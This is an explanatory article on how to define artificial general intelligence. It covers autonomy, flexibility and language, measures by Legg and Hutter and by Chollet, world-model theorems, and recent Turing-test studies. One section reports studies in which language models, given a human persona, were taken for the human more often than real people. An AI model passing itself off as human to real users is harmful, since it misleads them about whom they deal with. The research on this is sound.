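# Artificial general intelligence as independent, flexible, language-using AI, and whether it will become the dominant form of AI

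## What AGI means and what it would be for it to dominate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can deal with many different kinds of task. By contrast, developers build or train narrow AI, also called specialised AI, for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess. AGI has no official definition, and researchers and companies define it in different ways. Under one definition, an AGI can act independently and flexibly across many kinds of task and communicate in human-like conceptual language, meaning language whose words stand for concepts that a speaker can combine, reason with and apply to new cases.

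Different people emphasize different parts of this definition. OpenAI puts independence first. Its 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that tests AI systems, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording also sets an economic standard and doesn't mention language. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses flexibility. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his definition in a table of rival ones: an intelligence "that is flexible and general", about as resourceful and reliable as a human one. Fewer people emphasize language. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) come closest to combining independence and flexibility. They list autonomous, goal-driven action and the flexible use of knowledge in new contexts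 among AGI's main features, and argue that people depend on language to represent abstract concepts and reason with them.

### Three systems in a chess club

A chess club might use three AI systems. One is a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human. It picks its own moves without anyone's approval. But it can only play chess, and a member cannot ask it why a move was bad.

The club also has a chatbot. Members ask it about openings, tax on prize money or how to word an awkward letter, so it handles many subjects in ordinary language. Each exchange starts with a person's question and ends with text that the person may use or ignore.

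The third system is an agent. The club secretary tells it to organise a one-day tournament for forty players on a budget of £600. It compares halls, books one, writes to the players, draws up the pairings and orders the trophies. When the hall cancels, it finds another and tells everyone. It is the only one of the three systems that combines range, independence and language, and so the only candidate for AGI. Whether it qualifies depends on what else it could do with as little help, such as keeping the club's accounts or settling a quarrel between two members.

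Autonomy and generality also diverge in real systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including these two. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, got 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, got 2 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could also use software tools, got 3 for both. A Waymo driverless car, which can only drive, got the highest autonomy score, 4, but 2 for generality. These models are now old, but their scores illustrate a problem with defining AGI by independence alone. AlphaGo tied with Claude on autonomy because the scale measures how much supervision a system needs at its own job, however narrow that job is, so such a definition would include a Go program.

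An AI can also act independently without being competent. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted leave to anyone who asked and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. It acted independently across several kinds of task, but whether that makes it more general depends on how well a system has to do a task before the task counts. The two-ability definition does not set that standard.

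### Models, harnesses, agents and tools

The club's chatbot and its tournament agent could contain the same model. A model is a mathematical function that developers fit to large amounts of data. It takes an input and returns an output. For a large language model, both are text. Developers call such a model general-purpose because it can be used for many tasks. On its own, it does nothing between inputs.

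A harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its progress and when it may stop. Its core is a loop, described in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). The software gives the model a description of the current state of the job. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as sending an email to a hall. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the next input and runs the model again, until the job looks complete. Notes saved in files let the work continue from one session to the next. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as harnesses.

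The claim that a particular model is or is not AGI is therefore incomplete. The tournament agent's independence comes from the model and the harness together, and the same model in a chat window would have very little of it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train leading models with specific harnesses already in place, so the harness also shapes the model.

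Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes delegation. Anthropic emphasizes control, describing agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For most purposes, it is enough to say that an agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes, a description that fits both companies' definitions.

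Tool AI gives answers or does bounded steps, while a person decides what to do. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them for the driver to follow. An agent might do the same calculation and then drive the route itself.

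Tool AI is different from narrow AI. The chatbot is a tool with a wide range, and the driverless car is a narrow agent. The chess engine is a tool when someone uses it to review a finished game and a narrow agent when it plays one. Systems built on language models can also be either tools or agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how developers could run the same agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels of autonomy, depending on the role they leave to the user.

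### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He meant AI that would at least match the human brain in speed and complexity, could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle.

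Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and a second group came up with it a few years later. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel considered too edgy because narrow AI is real too, as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". But Peter Voss, another researcher in the circle, told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. According to Huxiu, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase first.

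The obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for rejecting it. It implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built a champion chess program, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

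The group wanted a name for the field's original aim. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while perfecting single-task systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else in the field, and notes that some of the supposedly trivial work on games later helped advance AI in general. The name still stuck, and Goertzel helped organise a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, followed by a yearly conference series from 2008.

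The term AGI has narrowed since Gubrud's paper. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's examples of the mine and the aircraft would fall outside many current definitions.

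### Human-level AI, superintelligence and consciousness

Writers often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but human-level AI is defined by comparison with people. Surveys of experts, for example, often ask about machines that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, a standard that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the field's definitions. Some definitions of AGI also include a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The two-ability definition includes no such standard. A system could act independently across a great many tasks while being either worse or better than people at most of them. As the Alignment Forum's entry on AGI notes, it could also have a very different mix of abilities from any human.

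*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a stronger argument for keeping the ideas separate. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, so "human" is not a fixed point of comparison. Human competence is also adapted to a fairly narrow set of problems, so matching it would not prove generality in any formal sense. The objection about the comparison group is fair, but researchers can address it in practice by specifying which group they mean.

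Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades systems against percentiles of skilled adults. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it keeps performance, generality and autonomy on separate scales. Superintelligence is the performance level at which a general system beats every human. A narrow system can reach the same level in its own field, and the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts the chess engine Stockfish at the highest level, superhuman, in the narrow column. The club's engine is therefore superhuman but narrow, while its tournament agent could be general even if it isn't superhuman at anything.

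Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it is an AGI. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious", because what counted was whether they could do the work. Mumuni and Mumuni likewise separate AGI from strong AI, which in their usage would have subjective experience and emotions. Somewhat inconsistently, they later describe the ability to feel sensations as essential for general intelligence. Even if that were right, it would be a claim about what it takes to build an AGI, not about what the term means. The chess club can establish that its agent ran the tournament without knowing whether the agent felt anything.

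### Four meanings of "dominant"

The claim that AGI will become the dominant form of AI could mean that people use it more than any other kind, that they spend the most on it, that it uses the most computing power, or that it makes the most decisions without a person. Even in a chess club, different kinds of AI can lead on different measures. The figures below are invented and cover one month in a club of 200 members.

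| | Members who use it | Club spending | Computing power | Decisions no person approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 150 | £0 | Very little; it runs on members' phones | 60,000 moves |
| Chatbot | 180 | £900 | 1.8 million words processed | None |
| Agent | 1 | £75 | 25 million words processed | 500 |

The chatbot leads on use, and also on spending because the club pays £5 for each member who has an account. The agent has one user but needs far more computing power. Its harness runs the model 500 times that month, with about 50,000 words of emails, prices and notes each time, while the chatbot handles 1,800 exchanges of about 1,000 words each. The free chess engine makes by far the most decisions without anyone's approval, because 150 members each play it ten games of forty moves.

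Nobody would conclude that the chess engine runs the club. A raw count of decisions treats a pawn move and a hall booking as equal, so the measure needs to weight decisions by their consequences. The efficacy scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework could help. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. AlphaGo scores 1 on it and the Waymo car scores 4.

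Attribution is also a problem. If the agent uses the chess engine to set puzzles for a junior event, a general system and a narrow one each do part of the work, and someone has to decide how to count it.

The criteria raise two questions. The first is whether they describe a real kind of system or only abilities that happen to occur together in some products. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Her reason is that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and partly for that reason they are poor long-term planners. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was welcoming journalists to the AGI era by September 2026.

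If AGI is a real kind of AI, the other question is whether it will win out over narrower and more dependent systems. A wide range of abilities would not be enough to guarantee that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that to change a whole society, a technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Which kind of AI dominates may also depend on the measure used, as in the chess club example.

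## Independent and flexible action as a criterion

In 1998 the computer scientists Nicholas Jennings, Katia Sycara and Michael Wooldridge defined an agent as a computer system capable of "flexible autonomous action" to meet the objectives its designers set. By "flexible" they meant that the system responds promptly to changes, takes the initiative and interacts with people and other agents. Wooldridge's simpler 1999 definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, requires only "autonomous action in some environment". A thermostat meets this definition because it turns the heating on without anyone's approval. But it isn't flexible, because it can only respond to an open window by running the heating for longer.

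The argument for treating flexible action as the mark of general intelligence is that a single skill proves little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explains that people tend to overrate such skills because a person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also help with other things, while a machine can play well without those abilities. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell observed that chess players plan, evaluate positions and learn in several ways, and many researchers assumed that a winning program would need the same abilities. Deep Blue won in 1997 without them, and researchers learned little about human thought from its victory.

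Chollet gives a later example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably defeated it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Performance on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence of flexibility than performance on familiar ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine that someone changes the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. This example also connects flexibility with independence, because a system that engineers have to rework for every new situation depends on their flexibility.

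Judging by performance also works for any system, whatever is inside it. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to tests of this kind. In principle, a machine could pass a test of conversation by looking up every answer in an enormous table, and few people would call that intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that how a system works inside doesn't matter if it performs well in a wide range of environments. Unfamiliar tasks also make the table much harder to build, because its makers would have to anticipate every task.

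### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that definition into a formula. In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

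The rewards represent goals, so the same framework covers games, puzzles and jobs. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from any environment at 1, so an agent's expected total in an environment, which they call V, is a score between 0 and 1.

They then combine the scores from every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so a simple average is impossible and some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They measure simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each additional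 bit halves the weight, which gives the formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments.

An invented example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist guesses coins perfectly but fails in the other two environments, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
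|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.25** | **0.197** |
| **Plain average** | | | **0.33** | **0.6** |

The specialist wins under Legg and Hutter's weights, but the generalist wins easily if the three games count equally. To catch up under the original weights, the generalist would have to earn about 0.76 in every game. The result also depends on which game the specialist plays. A specialist in the card game would score only 0.0156, less than a tenth of the generalist's score. Legg and Hutter give a similar account of Deep Blue, which gets a very low score because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. An agent that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

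Any measure of generality therefore depends on its weights, and Legg and Hutter's weights are not entirely objective. K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the machine that runs the program. Switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That change is small relative to a large K, but each extra bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

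Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. For example, if a machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and any other leads to none, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first move. The choice of machine can also give a low score to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one had failed.

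*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights for a different reason. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because simple environments are not necessarily the ones that matter, and a person choosing an AI system might well care more about the card game than the coins.

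Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which environments to include, as in the example above. Including every possible problem doesn't help either. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so no system would be more general than another.

Even people seem narrow when judged on a wide enough set of tasks. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, a standard that humans fail. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that scrambles the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a fixed pattern. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, even though the scrambled signal contains the same information. Chollet points out that people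 are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route.

Chollet concludes that a measure of general intelligence should use tasks within human experience, because those are the only tasks people can meaningfully assess. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure without any human bias. Chollet's choice seems more useful for judging AGI. It makes "general" mean "general across the things people do", though people can still disagree about how much each of those things should count.

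Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly, also, because no program can work out K for every environment. They suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test is "not straightforward".

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from the old ones. Suppose two systems begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a card game, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's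 definition the first is far more intelligent.

His main argument is that developers can "buy" skill, either by writing their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. In the extreme case, a program could store good responses to a vast number of situations in a video game, and use the response stored for whichever situation was closest to the current one. With unlimited data, the program would beat any video game, even though it could barely generalise.

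Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation:

- Robustness is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs that the system has not seen before.
- Flexibility is the ability to handle a broad category of tasks without further human intervention, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would be flexible.
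- Generality is the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience, when they have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that even the most advanced AI systems were arguably not flexible, and that only humans and possibly other intelligent species could handle entirely new tasks. He wrote this before the current generation of language models, so his categories are now more useful than his assessment of AI systems.

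To measure the ability to learn, François Chollet proposed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now in its third version, ARC-AGI-3. A system has to work out the rule behind each puzzle. The original puzzles assume only knowledge of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry, which people seem to be born with. They leave out language and anything else a person has to learn, so that neither humans nor machines can benefit from extra knowledge.

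*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence "reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency", but agrees that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss the underlying disagreement using the example of a young child, who may learn faster than an adult but can do much less. Whether the child counts as more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means the ability to learn or the ability to do things.

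The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Legg and Hutter's measure counts rewards from the first turn, so an agent that learns slowly loses points. But the measure doesn't penalise an agent for starting with the answers. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could do well just by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period, because later rewards contribute very little in their version of the measure. Chollet worries about exactly this kind of skill, which is supplied in advance.

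His argument matters more for testing than for defining AGI. If a system could do almost any work that people do, it would be odd to deny that it was general just because its training had been expensive. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a particular task done. But nobody can test a system on every task, so testers have to infer the rest from a sample. A high score is weak evidence of ability on the other tasks if the developers prepared for the sampled ones, and much stronger evidence if the sampled tasks were new to both the system and its developers.

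### Whether independence belongs in the definition

Flexibility in Chollet's sense already includes some independence, since the system has to cope "without further human intervention". It is unclear whether a definition of AGI should also mention independence separately. OpenAI's charter does so by describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems", and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

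*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and sets minimum autonomy scores for particular levels. But even systems at its lowest level, fixed automation, score at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted work, though they fail when the work changes slightly.

The "Levels of AGI" framework takes the opposite approach. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2023, and it classifies systems by performance and generality alone. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels of performance:

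- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Under the framework, AlphaGo was a virtuoso narrow system. A competent AGI would match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The language models of around 2024 were only emerging AGI.

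This approach supplies the standard of competence that the two-ability definition lacks, so the AI that ran a San Francisco shop at a loss would get little credit for the range of tasks it took on. But a system's generality then depends on the standard chosen, so the same system might be very general at the emerging level and quite narrow at the expert level.

The framework's separate autonomy scale describes how people and the system work together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the clarity of this arrangement, but criticizes the framework for not fully specifying how percentiles translate into levels and for having no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing tests. Those decisions remain with Google DeepMind, which also builds the systems. A follow-up to the framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing tests do not cover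 the full range of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. It proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy and generality separately, but to describe agents rather than define AGI. They grade each on a scale with five levels above zero. They also grade efficacy and goal complexity, with goal complexity ranging from a single simple aim to goals the system sets for itself.

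| Level | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Cannot do any task |
| 1 | Does one task alone while a person directly oversees the rest | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Masters related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions | Works in areas that need different abilities |
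| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Works in most areas of human cognition |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Does every human cognitive task |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied on autonomy, but goal complexity helps to separate them. AlphaGo scored 2 because its only goal was to win at Go. Claude scored 4 because it could coordinate several objectives over a long series of actions.

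Much of the disagreement comes from using "independent" to mean both able to work without help and allowed to. People decide what a system is allowed to do, and they can change that quickly without changing its abilities, just as a trainee surgeon is no less skilled when a senior colleague is in the room. It therefore makes sense to grade permission separately, as "Levels of AGI" does.

The ability to work without help is harder to leave out of the definition. If a chatbot gives advice and a person checks it, fixes the mistakes and decides what to do next, good results show what the two can do together. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same limitation, because it scores whatever chooses the actions, which they note could even be a human pressing buttons. To find out how flexible the system itself is, a tester has to remove the person, at least during the test. So independence belongs in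 the definition as an ability, which a system could have even if nobody ever let it act alone.

### What a flexible agent must know

Definitions based on performance don't directly specify what is inside a system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it sensed, without any internal representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is impossible for a certain kind of flexible agent.

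By a world model they mean a set of estimated probabilities. For each state of the environment and each action, the model gives the chance of each possible next state. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and does not act at random.

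The agent takes a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have several ordered steps and include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The number of steps is the goal's depth. On every goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, the agent must succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent would.

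The theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an approximate world model from its choices alone. The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. A researcher tells it to push the door 100 times and bet on whether the door will open more than 50 times, with its first action committing it to one bet. A competent robot bets on more than 50. The researcher then repeats the task with higher numbers, and somewhere around 70 the robot changes its bet. The researcher can estimate the probability from the number at which this happens, even if the robot has no way of stating it.

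The theorem also limits how wrong the recovered model can be. If P is the true probability of some change, the error is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of up to 101 steps gives an error of at most 0.1, and with 10,001 steps the limit falls to 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the 101-step agent's error could be about six times the probability itself, so its model might contain almost no information about the event.

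Agents need a world model when they have to plan several steps ahead, but not when their goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues describe a short-sighted agent whose choices are the best possible whatever the probabilities of their outcomes, so its behaviour reveals nothing about those probabilities.

They also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved with the length of the goals at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect consistency, although the test environment was much simpler than real settings such as an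 office or a street.

Flexibility therefore has limits. Training an agent to handle many long tasks is at least as hard as learning how its surroundings work. If those surroundings are too complex or unpredictable to learn in advance, the agent will have to learn as it goes, and it is not guaranteed to succeed.

Developers have been quick to use the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates agents' environments, cites it as proof that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". This summary is fair but omits several restrictions. For example, the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which real agents rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden information and randomness.

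A restriction that matters more for flexibility is that the theorem covers new goals only in a familiar world. A robot that could achieve any goal in one warehouse would meet the theorem's conditions even if it could not find its way around another. Richens and colleagues point to earlier work showing that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned about causes, and they show that this requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar world. The theorem also does not work in reverse. An agent with an excellent world model could still plan badly, so finding a world model inside a system does not prove that the system is general.

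*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, the term means only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to recover the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

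This partly answers Block and Searle. Suppose someone built an enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal in some environment. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design, so the table would contain a world model too. Its builders could not have filled it in correctly without somehow capturing how that environment works. But most people would still hesitate to say that a table understands anything.

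## Human-like conceptual language as a criterion

The two-ability definition of AGI requires human-like conceptual language, even though a system could act flexibly without any language. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only rewards, and Chollet designed his puzzles to leave language out. The two main arguments for requiring language are that conversation can test almost any mental ability and that a machine that cannot understand people would be of little use for most work.

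### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the first argument in 1950. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of his "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. In a second version, a computer takes the man's part and tries to pass as human. It succeeds if interrogators misidentify it as often as they did the man.

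Turing chose conversation because an interrogator can ask about anything, such as poetry, arithmetic or chess. The computer's developers cannot know the questions in advance, which is an advantage the game shares with other tests that use unfamiliar tasks.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Many later experimenters adopted five minutes as a time limit and 50% or 70% as a pass mark, but Temtsin and colleagues point out that Turing's rules contain neither a time limit nor a pass mark. In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed.

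### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) make the second, more practical argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, where they consider what work an AGI could do that people and narrow AI could not. A robot that moves goods would have to follow instructions and react to a shouted warning, even if it could only answer "Yes, master". A system that handles insurance claims would have to understand the documents exactly, and one that deals with customers would have to discuss whatever they raised. They conclude that mastery of language is necessary for AGI.

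They set a high standard for that mastery. The machine must keep up a conversation of any length without the other person having to make allowances for it. It must also speak aloud, see the other person's face and gestures, and sometimes take the initiative.

Their examples support a weaker conclusion. The robot has to understand people, but it doesn't have to be good company. Usefulness is also different from intelligence, since a traveller who cannot speak the local language is less useful there but no less intelligent.

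Landgrebe and Smith also claim that no machine can meet their standard. Their argument has four steps:

1. No mathematical model can represent how people behave in dialogue.
2. A computer program can only carry out what a mathematical model represents, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. An AGI would have to reproduce it.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

They give three reasons for the first step. One is that dialogue violates the assumptions behind the available models. Many models of processes over time assume the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the present one. But in the seventh round of a conversation, Mary may say something that makes sense only in light of the third. Her remark may also remind Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his reply will then seem unrelated to what she said.

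Another reason is that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no collection of examples could be large enough to train a machine. Finally, people leave much of their meaning unstated, and nobody can record how a listener interprets a remark. In Landgrebe and Smith's example, "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died", a listener has to decide who or what died.

The systems of 2019 seemed to support these views. Chatbots gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and lost track of the conversation, and the language model GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in one test.

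### Turing tests since 2025

Language models have since done much better. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games with 284 people, who were either UC San Diego students or paid online participants. In each game an interrogator typed messages to a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was human. Models did best when told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games with this persona, so they chose it more often than the real person. Without the persona, the figure fell to 36%.

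Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games. In a further study with 15-minute games, they took GPT-5 for the human in 59%.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit and ran Turing's man-and-woman game as a comparison. Interrogators identified the woman in 16 of 37 games, but they identified the computer, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37.

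The third test took place in Finland, in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the final verdicts, 47% of judges were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided.

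| Test | System | Games | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 27% |
| San Diego, 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 with persona | 247 | 44% |
| San Diego, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 64% |
| San Diego, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 133 | 77% |
| San Diego, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 41% |
| Canterbury, no limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 37 | 97% |
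| Finland, no limit | ChatGPT 5.2 | 36 | 47% |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but their own data give this little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and it was told to use formal language while making frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for imitating a student.

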